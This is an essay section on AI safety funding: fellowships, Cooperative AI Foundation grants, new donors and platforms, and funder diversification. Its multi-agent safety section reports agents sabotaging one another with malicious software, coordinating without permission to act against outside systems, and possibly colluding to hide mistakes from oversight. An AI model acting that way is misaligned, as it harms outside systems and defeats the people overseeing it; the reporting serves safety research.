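
Some fellows produced useful work within about a year. Stephen Casper, Xin Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar, from the class of 2022, worked on a 2023 paper about the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models using people's ratings of their answers. Casper also contributed to two papers that year on finding inputs that make language models misbehave. Yawen Duan, who joined in 2023, helped write a broad survey of alignment research published that year.

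The class of 2022 entered the program shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Few applicants could have planned a doctorate around the models that followed, but several fellows were publishing on them by the next summer. A grant for a fixed project would have made it harder for those fellows to change topics.

Zhijing Jin, also from the class of 2022, is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto and leads a research group there. The Future of Life Institute lists 11 papers under the group's name, one from 2022, two from 2024 and eight from 2025. One of the 11 is the public goods experiment described in the previous section, in which models trained to reason often became free riders. Jin now trains other researchers, so the institute's money may keep producing results long after the fellowship. Anwar may also have moved toward work on groups of agents, since the Cooperative AI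 Foundation has listed a research analyst of that name.

These are the successes the institute chose to list. It names papers by only five of its 15 technical doctoral fellows and mentions a later job only for Jin. For instance, it lists no papers by Caspar Oesterheld, who works on game theory and decision theory at Carnegie Mellon. Almost all the listed research is about current language models, so the institute's long fellowships have not so far mainly funded long-horizon research.

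It is also unclear how much of this work the fellowships caused. Nine of the 15 doctoral fellows were at Berkeley, Stanford or MIT, where science students usually get funding anyway. The fellowship may have mattered more to those nine for letting them choose their subject than for letting them do a doctorate.

### A doctorate as a bet on timelines

Suppose a student applies in November 2025, starts in September 2026, publishes a first useful paper a year later and finishes after five years. The table shows the chance that each step comes before transformative AI, assuming the same chance of arrival every year, as in the earlier calculation for academic grants.

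| Median arrival, counted from the application | First useful paper | End of the doctorate | Ten years into a later career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 54% | 13% | 0.4% |
| 5 years | 78% | 45% | 11% |
| 15 years | 92% | 76% | 48% |

If the median is two years, the benefit of training usually comes too late, as it does with students on academic grants, though the funder can still reasonably hope for a paper or two. Results can come slowly. Most of Jin's listed papers, for example, date from the fourth year after the fellowship class began.

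Even a funder with short timelines has some reason to support doctoral students, because a student costs much less than an experienced researcher and may publish early. But it would want students who can start useful work at once, and it would be less willing to guarantee funding for the fourth and fifth years.

### The employment pledge

Fellows must pledge to donate half their gross pay, including stock, if they join certain AI companies within two years of finishing. The pledge covers companies that are racing to build AI at or beyond human level and aren't pushing for strong binding regulation. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. A former fellow earning $400,000 a year would donate $200,000 a year, and the pledge has no stated end date for the payments.

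The institute believes that taking such a job, even on a safety team, does humanity more harm than good, and it wants to build a research community without financial conflicts of interest. But the pledge may delay the benefits of the fellows' research, because a new safety method reaches a deployed model fastest when its inventor works for the company that trains the model. The pledge could also put off good applicants who want to keep their options open.

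This disagreement depends on what company safety teams achieve. If they mostly help companies keep racing, the institute loses little by keeping its fellows away. If they prevent serious failures, the institute loses a lot through the pledge, especially when timelines are short and ideas have little time to spread through published papers.

### A foundation for one field

The Cooperative AI Foundation's money came from one donor, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic Ventures), which committed $15 million in 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*. Unlike most funders, the foundation states a horizon of 10 to 20 years or longer, and it wants to fund improvements over that period that would be unlikely without its support.

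The Cooperative AI Foundation's grants are comparatively short. Its *Research Grants 2025* limits projects to two years, and early-career projects to one year and £100,000. Earlier grants ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median of about £150,000.

The foundation's two lists of grants, which run to July 2025, contain 17 awards worth roughly $3.7 million after currency conversion. That is about a quarter of the original commitment, although the lists omit a few recent awards and the foundation also pays for staff, fellowships, contests and summer schools. The donor made a large commitment early, and the foundation kept much of its freedom to decide how to use it.

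The longest grant, $500,000 from 2021 to 2025, went to a new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, led by Vincent Conitzer, for decision theory and game theory that could help advanced AI agents cooperate. Joseph Halpern at Cornell received $124,000 to define intention, including intentions shared by a group. Both grants fit the narrow theory count used earlier and together make up about 17% of the listed money. Adding three projects that mix mathematics with simulations or experiments raises the share to about 32%. The comparable figures for the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2022 are 3% and 9%, though the Carnegie Mellon grant accounts for most of the foundation's narrow count.

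The Cooperative AI Foundation's rules for applicants help explain this. It is less likely to fund work that depends on features of current systems that it expects to change, or theory whose assumptions are too restrictive for the results to be informative about real AI. The AI Safety Fund had almost the opposite rule, requiring research on deployed models.

### When well-behaved agents cause harm together

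Multi-agent safety is the study of harm that arises from how AI systems interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) argued in its strategy that systems that are safe on their own can still contribute to harm as a group.

In one Anthropic experiment, for example, researchers put several agents to work on the same codebase and gave them conflicting instructions, such as translating it into different programming languages. Each job is harmless on its own, but when one agent rewrites a file, it undoes another's work, so each agent can finish only if the others stop. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the agents tried to shut one another down and that some escalated to sabotage with malicious software. A safety test in which each agent worked on the codebase alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

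Testing every combination of agents isn't practical. A company with 1,000 different agents can test each one individually, but they form 499,500 pairs and many more larger groups. Researchers therefore want to know which safety properties carry over from individuals to groups. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond have shown that agents that would each let people correct them can form a group that people can't correct.

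Agents can also cooperate in ways people don't want. If one agent is supposed to check another's work, an agreement between them to hide mistakes would defeat the purpose. For this reason, the foundation's 2024 strategy includes controlling cooperation between AI systems as well as encouraging it.

In 2021 these problems seemed distant because companies had not yet released many autonomous agents. Researchers mostly had to use theory and simulated games. For example, the foundation paid for a 2023 contest in which 117 teams built agents that had to bargain and coordinate with unfamiliar partners. It also funded work on opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its moves partly to influence what the others learn. Nobody could check how well such results applied to agents in ordinary use.

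### A distant problem arrives early

The Cooperative AI Foundation now says that advanced agents are entering society on "much shorter timelines" than it had expected. In *Chief Executive Officer*, a 2026 job advertisement, it concedes that its activities, research priorities and even basic understanding of the field may have to change. Fernández Ashman (2026) announced in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* that Brigit Goebelbecker of the UK's AI Security Institute would take the job in October.

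Events support this view. In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* (2025) introduced a study by Hammond and colleagues, who warned that groups of agents could develop dangerous abilities or goals that no single member had. By August 2026, several serious incidents had involved more than one agent. In some, agents coordinated without permission during security tests and acted against outside systems. In another, hackers split an espionage campaign into tasks that looked harmless to the agents carrying them out.

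Anderson, who works for the foundation, thinks these incidents confirm the earlier warnings, but also reports facts that weaken that conclusion. OpenAI had switched off some monitoring during the tests that led to one incident. The agents were probably already looking for ways to cheat before they found one another. Anthropic also found that coordinated agents discovered about as many software flaws as separate agents when both used the same amount of computation. Some of the harm may therefore have come from ordinary misbehavior by many agents at once, which better training of individual agents could reduce.

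Demand for practical work is now clear. In the reports that companies publish with their models, Anderson found only one multi-agent test besides some basic tests of one Anthropic model, so a good new test could be useful within months. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for the Australian government on deploying agents across organizational boundaries. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026) warns that existing risk management isn't equipped for such settings.

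The foundation's largest call also leans toward the near term. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offers up to $10 million, more than twice the value of the 17 earlier grants. ARIA is a British government research agency. Three of the call's four areas could produce something usable within about three years:

- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces;
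- stress tests of the systems that agents use to prove their identity, build a reputation or make binding promises;
- methods for monitoring large groups of agents and limiting the harm they do.

The fourth area is the science of agent networks, including how collective abilities emerge as a network grows. This will probably take longer because most teams of agents still work for a single company or person, and researchers are only beginning to see large groups whose members serve different owners. The theory of how to keep such groups safe is still long-horizon research, although much of the testing and monitoring no longer is.

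Some of the older theory has become testable too. Matīss Apinis, one of the foundation's 2026 fellows, builds tests of how language models reason when another agent can predict their choices. Philosophers have argued about such problems for decades. Researchers can now give these problems to a model and record its answers, although the answers don't show which way of reasoning is right.

### Shrinking fellowships

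The foundation began its own doctoral fellowship with terms fairly close to the institute's. It has since cut the money sharply:

| Cohort | Applications | Fellows | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 177 | 16 | Up to $40,000 a year for living costs, plus tuition if needed |
| 2026 | 240 | 14 | Research budgets for everyone; up to $40,000 a year for living costs for the top-ranked few |
| 2027 | Open until December 20 | Not yet chosen | $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, and $600 for wellbeing |

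The Cooperative AI Foundation first promised to renew its PhD fellowships annually, for up to three years, as long as fellows kept working on cooperative AI. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) limits help with living costs to "Scholars", who ranked in the top 1% of applicants, or two or three people out of 240 applications. Under *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, no fellows receive a living stipend or tuition, and they can extend each year only if the foundation has allocated enough money.

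The foundation doesn't give a reason for the change. Smaller awards can reach more people, and many doctoral students already have a salary but not enough computing power. Smaller awards also make it easier for the foundation to redirect its spending when it revises its research priorities in 2027. But a $7,600 award isn't enough to bring in someone who has no other way to pay for a doctorate. *PIBBSS Fellowship 2025 Bounties and Cooperative AI Track* describes a cheaper way to recruit people, in which the foundation paid for up to six places on an existing program for researchers from other disciplines.

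### Dual use and a small circle

Making AI better at cooperation could also make it more dangerous. An agent that understands what others want can find a fair compromise or manipulate them, and the ability to make believable promises also helps it make believable threats. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges this risk and tries to fund research that advances the helpful abilities faster than the harmful ones. It asks fellowship applicants how their work could do harm, and has funded a researcher at Uppsala University to measure AI's ability to coerce.

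That policy is sensible but hard to apply. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to other agents, which contributed to one of the 2026 incidents. Developers may have seen that willingness as a benefit until the agents began to follow one another into misconduct.

Conflicts of interest are another concern. Vincent Conitzer, Jakob Foerster and Natasha Jaques have all received grants and are listed as advisers to the foundation, and another grantee, Akbir Khan, is listed as an affiliate. Their projects account for nearly a third of the listed grant money. At least one member of the first fellowship cohort, Chandler Smith, already worked for the foundation. The lists don't show whether the advisers took on that role before or after their grants. A new field also has few senior researchers to choose from. To address these conflicts,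 the foundation gives outside reviewers an important part in judging applications from its own advisers, affiliates and contractors.

The foundation is much closer to AI companies than the institute is. Its six listed trustees include two people from Google DeepMind and one from Microsoft. Google DeepMind is also a partner in the $10 million call, whereas one of the institute's Buterin fellows who went to work there would have to give away half their pay. Close contact could help the foundation's research reach deployed agents quickly, but it could also make the foundation reluctant to fund work that would embarrass a partner.

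Neither funder can yet show much evidence of long-term results. Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, acknowledges that the foundation's work typically takes years to have a measurable effect, so its first impact report mostly describes activities. It reports, for example, that 74% of people at a summer school felt more motivated to work in the field, which is weak evidence about whether AI will be safer.

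### What an early commitment costs

A funder that promises five years of support can't use the money elsewhere if its estimate of AI timelines changes. Suppose it has enough to fund one student for five years and will learn after two years whether timelines are short or long, with a 50% chance of each. A year of the student's work is worth 1 if timelines are short and 2 if they are long. If timelines are short, the funder could instead fund urgent work worth 3 a year.

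If the funder commits to all five years, the expected value is

5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2) = 7.5.

If it commits to only two years and then chooses the better option, the expected value is

2 × 1.5 + 3 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2) = 10.5.

Flexibility is worth 3 units here. But a student with secure funding may take on a harder question, or may be more willing to enter the field. The five-year promise is better if security makes the student's work more than 40% more valuable (10.5 / 7.5 = 1.4). If the chance of short timelines is 10%, that threshold falls to 6%.

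The student can also change direction. Suppose the student learns that timelines are short and switches to urgent work worth 2.5 a year. The five-year promise is then worth 9.75, and security has to improve the work by only about 8%. The institute gives up less than the length of its promise suggests because its fellows can choose from a wide range of subjects. But it can't easily take back the money. The seven doctoral fellows in the classes of 2023 to 2025 could draw on their five years of funding until 2028 to 2030, depending on their class, whatever the institute decides about new applicants.

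The Cooperative AI Foundation can redirect its money within a year or two, but only within its field. It generally won't consider research on aligning one AI agent with one person. If that turned out to be the most urgent problem, the foundation would have to change its mission before it could do much to help. Its commitment to one subject has done it little harm so far, partly through luck, because agents arrived sooner than it expected and made the subject more important. The foundation now wants more donors so that it depends less on Macroscopic. Its 2027 fellowship terms put more of the risk on students, who must find another funder for their living costs and reapply each year for the foundation's smaller contribution.

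## Newer donors and the platforms that advise them

The Cooperative AI Foundation is looking for new donors just as AI companies are making many of their employees rich. Austin Chen noted in late November, in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), that Anthropic had gone public since mid-October. Some people with shares in AI companies want to spend part of their wealth on AI safety, but many of them are busy and know little about grantmaking.

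Some observers expect the new money to go to organizations that can absorb millions of dollars quickly, which would do little for theorists. If there is enough of it, though, funders may also lower their standards and pay for more speculative work, and theorists could then gain a lot.

### From AI wealth to grants

Nan Ransohoff, who led climate work at the payments company Stripe, estimates in *The third wave of American philanthropy* that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give. EA Funds cites this estimate in its case for the new Transformative AI Fund, and adds that Ransohoff expects much of the early spending to be on making the AI transition go well. The low estimate is about twenty times the combined figure for the largest AI safety funders in 2026, which is roughly $1.8 billion.

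An estimate like this depends on how much the shares are worth, what fraction the owners will give away, and how fast. The table shows how much wealth donors would have to set aside for charity to reach Ransohoff's figures at different rates of giving.

| Part of the money given away each year | Wealth needed for $37 billion a year | Wealth needed for $100 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $740 billion | $2 trillion |
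| 10% | $370 billion | $1 trillion |
| 20% | $185 billion | $500 billion |

US private foundations generally must pay out about 5% of their assets each year. At that rate, the high estimate requires $2 trillion of charitable wealth, which is plausible only if AI companies keep most of their value or grow.

Money that donors intend to give also has to go through several steps before it can pay a researcher's salary. Employees of a newly listed company usually have to wait months before they can sell their shares. They may then put the money in a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them an immediate tax deduction but has no legal deadline for making grants. Zvi Mowshowitz expects that, by default, many new donors will keep much of their money for a long time.

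Plans and actual giving already differ widely among the larger newcomers:

| Donor | Planned or expected | Given so far |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, all causes | $1 billion in 2026 | About $130 million by mid-2026 |
| Longview, AI safety | About $350 million in 2026 | About $177 million in the first half of 2026 |
| Macroscopic, AI safety | $100 million in 2026 | About $30 million in 2025 |

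Longview's $350 million comes from doubling its total for the first half of the year, so it is an extrapolation and not a promise.

### What one OpenAI shareholder funded

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of Manifund's regrantors, sold some of his OpenAI shares for the first time in 2025. He gave away more than ten times as much of his own money as in any earlier year and published a list explaining his choices. The last column applies the same rules as the earlier count of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's theory grants.

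| Recipient | Amount | Theory count |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $100,000 | Neither |
| Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons | $100,000 (Manifund's money) | Neither |
| Sahil, for work on live theory at Groundless | $100,000 | Narrow |
| ACS Research | $50,000 | Broad only |
| Janus, who explores how language models behave | $50,000 | Neither |
| A public debate about a possible intelligence explosion | About $25,000 | Neither |
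| Agent foundations conferences | $20,000 | Broad only |
| Palladium, a magazine about governance | $15,000 | Neither |

Of Ngo's own $360,000, 28% went to theory by the narrow count and 47% by the broad count. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's shares that year were 5.5% and 12.9%.

Ngo first gave on behalf of the AI safety community, but changed his mind during the year. He has only a tiny part of the community's money, and he has spent a lot of time developing unusual views, so he now thinks he should back projects he is unusually excited about. He would give Apart perhaps half as much today and wouldn't pay for the debate at all. He is much happier with his support for Janus, Sahil and Jan Kulveit of ACS Research, with whom he has some of his most productive research discussions. Ngo doesn't know whether Sahil's current plans can achieve Sahil's larger vision, but considers them worth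 betting on.

This is a good description of a long-horizon bet by someone who knows the researcher well. The grant is also a one-time gift. By the end of the list, Ngo had decided that the best way to bet on his own judgment was to hire his own research assistants. He expected this to take most of his donation budget for the next year, so the people he funded in 2025 can't count on a second grant.

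Most AI company employees don't spend their time discussing theories of agency, so an engineer who wants to give away $1 million may have no opinion about Sahil's work and no easy way to form one. Such a donor is more likely to give to a well-known organization or ask an adviser.

### What the larger newcomers fund

The OpenAI Foundation's biggest published grant list, *Supporting Communities* (2026), has nothing to do with safety research. It covers 163 US nonprofits that will share $50 million, an average of about $307,000 each. They include a California legal aid group that is testing AI for client intake and a Nashville jazz workshop that wants to make its concert archive searchable. Recipients can spend the money as they like and don't have to use OpenAI's products. In 2025, the foundation launched its first community fund, also of $50 million, and gave nothing to AI safety.

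The community grants are worth about 24 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the narrow theory group in 2026. They show that the foundation can fund many small organizations, but they provide little evidence of what it would want from alignment researchers.

Its safety money will come through an "AI resilience" team led by Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder. The team covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Most of these subjects seem to call for work that could be useful within a few years.

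OpenAI the company, not its foundation, has contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the £27 million that the AI Security Institute says the project now has in total. This is the clearest case of OpenAI money going to theoretical research, since the project funds mathematics and learning theory as well as experiments.

Longview has private funds for frontier AI and for digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences or interests. The digital minds fund could have a long horizon, because whether an AI could have interests is partly a philosophical question that may take many years to answer. But Longview prefers grants of at least $200,000, which is an obstacle for a theorist who works alone.

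Small donors can give to Longview's public Emerging Challenges Fund, which raised $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, or about $690 each. The fund requires each grantee to have a "legible theory of change", a public case for its impact that appeals to a wide range of donors. METR can easily explain why someone should test what AI models can do. A mathematician who thinks that researchers have misunderstood the concept of a goal would struggle to persuade that many donors, even if they were right. Longview doesn't apply this test to its other grants, so its private donors can fund work that is harder to explain.

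The funding call on middle powers from Astralis and Macroscopic shows how a donor's view of when advanced AI will arrive can shape a grant program. The Astralis Foundation thinks that AI able to automate AI research will probably arrive within a decade, and sees a serious possibility that it will come much sooner. It also thinks that middle powers such as the UK, Japan and the Netherlands are running out of time to influence how the US and China build it. These countries have leverage through the chip supply chain, their talent and their ability to act as neutral inspectors.

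Most Astralis grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. The first application takes under an hour, and Astralis aims to decide within eight weeks, or by December 18 for anyone who applied on the last day. Yoshua Bengio is one of six advisers. Nearly everything the call covers has to produce results before transformative AI arrives, including research on how middle powers could verify an agreement between the US and China. Astralis's plans to bring more people into the field may take longer to pay off.

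Macroscopic doesn't apply this horizon to everything it funds. A theorist whose work doesn't fit the middle-powers call could still get Macroscopic funding through the Cooperative AI Foundation.

### Splitting the bill on Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons is for donors who don't want to build a foundation. Each donor makes a funding order, a list that ranks projects and sets how much each should get before the next becomes a better use of the money. A donor can also rank evaluators the same way, for example by giving the first $500,000 to Alice's choices and then dividing the rest between Alice and Bob. The calculation is much like the one in the S-Process, but it handles several donors who can each trust different people.

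For example, donor A is giving $10 million in a round and donor B is giving $5 million. A wants a theory group to receive $100,000, and B wants it to receive $150,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, so A pays about $66,700 and B pays about $33,300. B pays the remaining $50,000. If A had no interest in the group, B would pay the whole $150,000, and A couldn't veto the grant.

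In ordinary philanthropy, B might wait, hoping A would pay first, but on the platform B gets A's contribution without waiting. B could still save $33,300 by hiding its interest in the first $100,000. Mowshowitz concedes that people can game the system to some extent, but thinks others would notice.

The platform also saves donors time. In the launch announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, Oliver Habryka suggests two to three hours for a donor who already has a trusted evaluator, about ten for one who must first decide whom to trust, and fifty for one who wants to choose projects directly. An employee with a demanding job is unlikely to find fifty hours every three months. Most such donors will defer to someone, so the time horizon of the research they fund will depend on whom they choose.

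Evaluators receive 2% of the money that donors direct through them, and the platform takes another 3%. An evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000, whether the money goes to one large organization or to fifty researchers who get $20,000 each. Fifty small grants take far more work, so the fee discourages evaluators from recommending small grants, including those for theory. It also gives them a reason to make recommendations that donors will like. Evaluators may, however, care more about their reputation than the money.

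Other rules help theorists. An application has only four required sections, individuals can apply, and evaluators can recommend people who haven't applied. Evaluators don't have to read every application, so a specialist can spend the whole round on one subject. Mowshowitz, one of the evaluators, plans to ignore most projects outside his areas of interest.

Donors can also let chosen people make grants between rounds. If one of these grantmakers gives a researcher $10,000, the first $10,000 allocated to that researcher in the next round goes back into the grantmaker's budget. Such a grant could cover a theorist's salary for a month or two while the round is under way.

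### The first round

Habryka expected the first round to give away $15 million to $25 million. In July 2026 he listed these tentative funders:

| Funder | Planned amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million |
| An anonymous donor | At least $3 million |
| A second anonymous donor | At least $2 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2 million |
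| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | About $2 million |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | About $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | About $100,000 |
| **Total** | **About $24.3 million** |

Tallinn, Moskovitz and the two funds account for 78% of the planned money, so most of it was to come from donors and institutions that already funded the field. Tallinn's condition also made the round fragile. If either Moskovitz or both anonymous donors had withdrawn, the others would have had only $9.3 million between them, and Tallinn could have withdrawn too.

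The seven evaluators confirmed for the round were Habryka, Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Caleb Parikh, the writer Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI. Yudkowsky and Soares know agent foundations as well as anyone, but Yudkowsky thinks timelines are now too short for the research to have much impact. Even an expert evaluator could therefore turn down a theory applicant because of timelines alone.

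Lightcone Commons has since decided the round's grants and published a report on them. The sums in the table are the July plans, which funders could change until the end of the round, and don't show how much went to theory. If a $24.3 million round gave the same shares as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, the narrow group would get about $800,000 (3.3%) and the broad group about $2.6 million (10.7%).

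The public record for that comparison will probably have gaps. Lightcone Commons lets funders decide whether to publish their grants and evaluators decide whether to publish their funding orders, according to the questions and answers on its *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. The Epistemics Fund is a themed program on the platform, sponsored by the nonprofit Ought. Its applicants also enter the general round automatically.

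Donors have two months to send the money after they lock in their choices, and the platform bans any who don't. If they locked in their choices around October 23, when Habryka planned to announce the recommendations, some grantees could still be waiting for their money in late December.

Even a successful applicant gets little long-term security. Donors can leave after any round, and Moskovitz made the rest of his $10 million for the first year conditional on how the first round went. Four rounds a year would give theorists more chances to apply, but nobody has promised to fund a ten-year program.

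### Small programs for unusual work

Some of the new programs seek speculative projects. The Corrigibility Research Fund rewards work on how to build an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Max Harms (2026) announced $48,000 in prizes, on top of $27,000 in July, for about two dozen researchers. Rubi Hudson received $14,000 for a method of constructing goals that accept later changes. Harms thought Hudson's work was perhaps the clearest advance among the past year's publications, but didn't consider any of them a huge leap.

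With a prize, the funder pays after seeing the result, so it doesn't have to predict which theory will work. The researcher takes the risk instead. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of winning $14,000 would win $1,400 on average, which is too little to justify leaving a job. Harms hopes that prizes will become large and regular enough for researchers to aim for them. The fund planned to award more than $60,000 in prizes in December and to make small grants through Lightcone Commons. The grants would help people who need money before they have results.

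The platform grantmaking.ai is offering $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Manifund, which distributes the money, says the round covers career changes and exploratory work by people with relevant accomplishments. Gavin Leech, one of the reviewers, says he is looking for "weird maybe-cool ideas". BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, also began making fast grants in 2026 and planned to give about $4 million.

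Nathan Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, describes a sense that the field may again be in a freewheeling period like the regranting boom of 2022, and asks which grants did the most harm then. This is one person's impression, and the sums are still much smaller than the Future Fund's.

### Will the money reach speculative work?

The best argument that it won't is that donors find large, familiar organizations easier to fund. Mowshowitz predicts that new donors will by default choose "legible, safe choices" or give to cautious institutions that all make the same mistakes, and will miss small and strange opportunities. He has an interest in this prediction because he earns fees on a platform that offers an alternative, but it fits how donors with a lot of money and little time behave. To spend $50 million, a donor would have to make more than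 200 theory grants of $235,000, but only ten grants of $5 million.

EA Funds is more hopeful about small grants, because they can start the organizations needed to use the new money. A first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens. According to EA Funds, Ransohoff thinks the next 12 to 18 months will matter disproportionately.

A lower funding bar would do more for theorists who work alone. Coefficient Giving, a large funder, has already halved its bar for global health and wellbeing grants, from about 2,000 units of benefit per dollar to about 1,000, because it expects more giving from its main donors and others. Partly for the same reason, it raised its 2026 budget for the global health charities that GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion.

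The change raises the amount the funder can pay for risky projects. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a letter from the policy group Balsa Research about the Jones Act, which restricts shipping between US ports. The letter quotes a calculation by Dylan Matthews of Coefficient Giving. At the new bar, the funder could pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance of getting the law repealed ten years early. At the old bar, it could have paid only $850,000 for the same chance. A theory project with a 1% chance of success would gain in the same way if an AI safety funder halved its bar, but Coefficient Giving's change applies to a different part of its portfolio.

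In AI safety, the results so far support the prediction about large organizations. When Moskovitz joined the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, the round's total grew far faster than its funding for the narrow theory group. Mowshowitz says he would have been happy to see his choices in that round get vastly more than it had to give, so he still saw room for more funding in the projects he liked. Coefficient Giving's $160 million for Resolution is about 30 times the combined $5 million that BlueDot and grantmaking.ai planned to give in small grants.

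Theory could still gain a lot from a tiny share of the new money. One percent of Ransohoff's low estimate would be $370 million a year, enough to fund about 1,600 groups at the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 average of $235,000 per group. The fund supported eight that year. There would be far too few theorists to use that much money, and training new ones takes years.

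## When a variety of funders hedges against uncertain timelines

New donors bring money and more people deciding what to fund. If most of today's funders are wrong about when transformative AI will arrive, a newcomer with different views might keep a neglected kind of research going. But a single funder who is unsure about timelines already has good reason to support research suited to both short and long ones. Funders also adjust their grants in response to what others fund, which can cancel out the effect of a newcomer's choices.

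### How one unsure funder would split its money

Suppose timelines will turn out to be either short or long, and a funder has 100 units of money to divide between near-term work and theory. For simplicity, near-term work is useful only if timelines are short, and theory only if they are long. Returns diminish, so four times as much money does only twice as much good. If the funder thinks short timelines have probability *q* and spends *x* on near-term work, the expected good is

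*q*√*x* + (1 − *q*)√(100 − *x*).

This is highest when the funder spends (*q* / (1 − *q*))² times as much on near-term work as on theory.

| Chance of short timelines | Near-term work | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16 | 84 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 60% | 69 | 31 |
| 90% | 99 | 1 |

At 60%, the split produces 7.2 units of expected good, compared with 6 if the funder spends everything on near-term work. So one funder can hedge alone. This result depends on diminishing returns. If every dollar did as much good as the last, the funder should spend everything on the more likely case.

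*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) makes a similar argument for a funder choosing between whole causes, such as farm animal welfare and global health. Karnofsky guessed that, past a certain point, giving ten times as much to one cause would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten causes, and a tenth of the budget would do 5 units of good in the best one and 1 unit in any of the others. By his guess, spending the whole budget on the best cause would do 10 units of good, while splitting it evenly would do 14 (5 + 9 × 1).

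Karnofsky didn't recommend diversifying for someone who gives $100,000 a year, or for someone highly confident that one cause is far better. A small donor doesn't give enough to run into diminishing returns, so they can reasonably give everything to theory if they think an extra dollar would do the most good there.

Funders should also consider how much good they could do under short and long timelines, which Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls "leverage". If success counts for twice as much when timelines are short, the funder who puts the chance of short timelines at 60% should raise the share of spending that goes to short-timelines work from 69% to 90%. Two funders with the same timelines can therefore reasonably spend very differently if their estimates of leverage differ.

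### What disagreement adds

Variety helps more when individual funders are too confident. Suppose the evidence supports a 60% chance of short timelines, but one funder believes 90% and another believes 30%. If the first controlled all the money, it would achieve 6.4 units of expected good. The second would achieve 6.0. If each had half the money and followed the table, 57% of the total would go to near-term work and 43% to theory. This split would achieve 7.15 units, close to the best possible 7.21.

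Their mistakes partly cancel because they lie in opposite directions. Two funders who both believed 90% would do no better than one.

### When one grant displaces another

The calculation above assumes that the funders ignore each other. Suppose instead that a large funder wants 70% of the field's money to go to near-term work and 30% to theory, and adjusts its grants to reach that split. Another donor gives only to theory. The field's total stays at 100, so the more money the theory donor controls, the less the large funder has.

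| Theory donor gives | Large funder gives to theory | Large funder gives to near-term work | Total for near-term work and theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 / 30 |
| 20 | 10 | 70 | 70 / 30 |
| 30 | 0 | 70 | 70 / 30 |
| 40 | 0 | 60 | 60 / 40 |

When the theory donor gives 20, the large funder gives only 10, so theory still gets 30. This is crowding out, in which one funder gives less to a cause because another has given more, and the total hardly changes. The theory donor can raise the total only by giving more than 30, because by then the large funder has already cut its contribution to zero.

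The economists Bergstrom, Blume and Varian proved a more general version in *On the private provision of public goods*, showing that moving a little wealth between contributors doesn't change the total they provide. A larger transfer can change who contributes, and then the total changes too.

Most of the crowding out remains even if the theory donor's money is new. If the large funder still has 100 and the donor adds 20, the field has 120, and the large funder wants 36 of that to go to theory. It therefore gives 16, so the donor's 20 raises theory's total by only 6. The other 14 in effect goes to near-term work.

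Complete crowding out requires donors who care only about how much a charity can spend, as the economist James Andreoni explains in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*. Many people also enjoy giving or want others to see them give, so they cut back less. Andreoni and Abigail Payne studied more than 8,000 US charities and found that private donations fell by about 75 cents for each dollar of government grants, mainly because the charities did less fundraising. But in a study of UK lottery grants, winning a grant seemed to attract other income, especially for small charities.

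The wider evidence is just as mixed. *Government support and charitable donations* (2017), a review of earlier estimates, found that an extra dollar of government support was associated with a 64-cent fall in donations in experiments but a 6-cent rise in other data.

None of these studies covers AI safety. Crowding out could be stronger there, because funders who compare the value of each extra dollar behave much like the donors in the theory. But few people can judge agent foundations research, so a grant from someone able to judge it may persuade others to give. Evan Hubinger's support for Timaeus persuaded other Manifund regrantors to give.

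### Agreeing on who pays

Funders can limit crowding out by agreeing on shares. GiveWell describes a real case in *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014). It thought SCI, a charity it recommended to donors, should raise at most $6.3 million. A donor who planned to give SCI $1 million would have set the maximum at $8.3 million.

If GiveWell had counted the donor's gift toward its target, SCI would still have raised $6.3 million. If the donor had kept the plan secret and given last, SCI would have raised $7.3 million. GiveWell and the donor agreed on $6.8 million, so half of the gift added to the total. Counting the whole gift toward the target would have given donors a reason to hide their plans.

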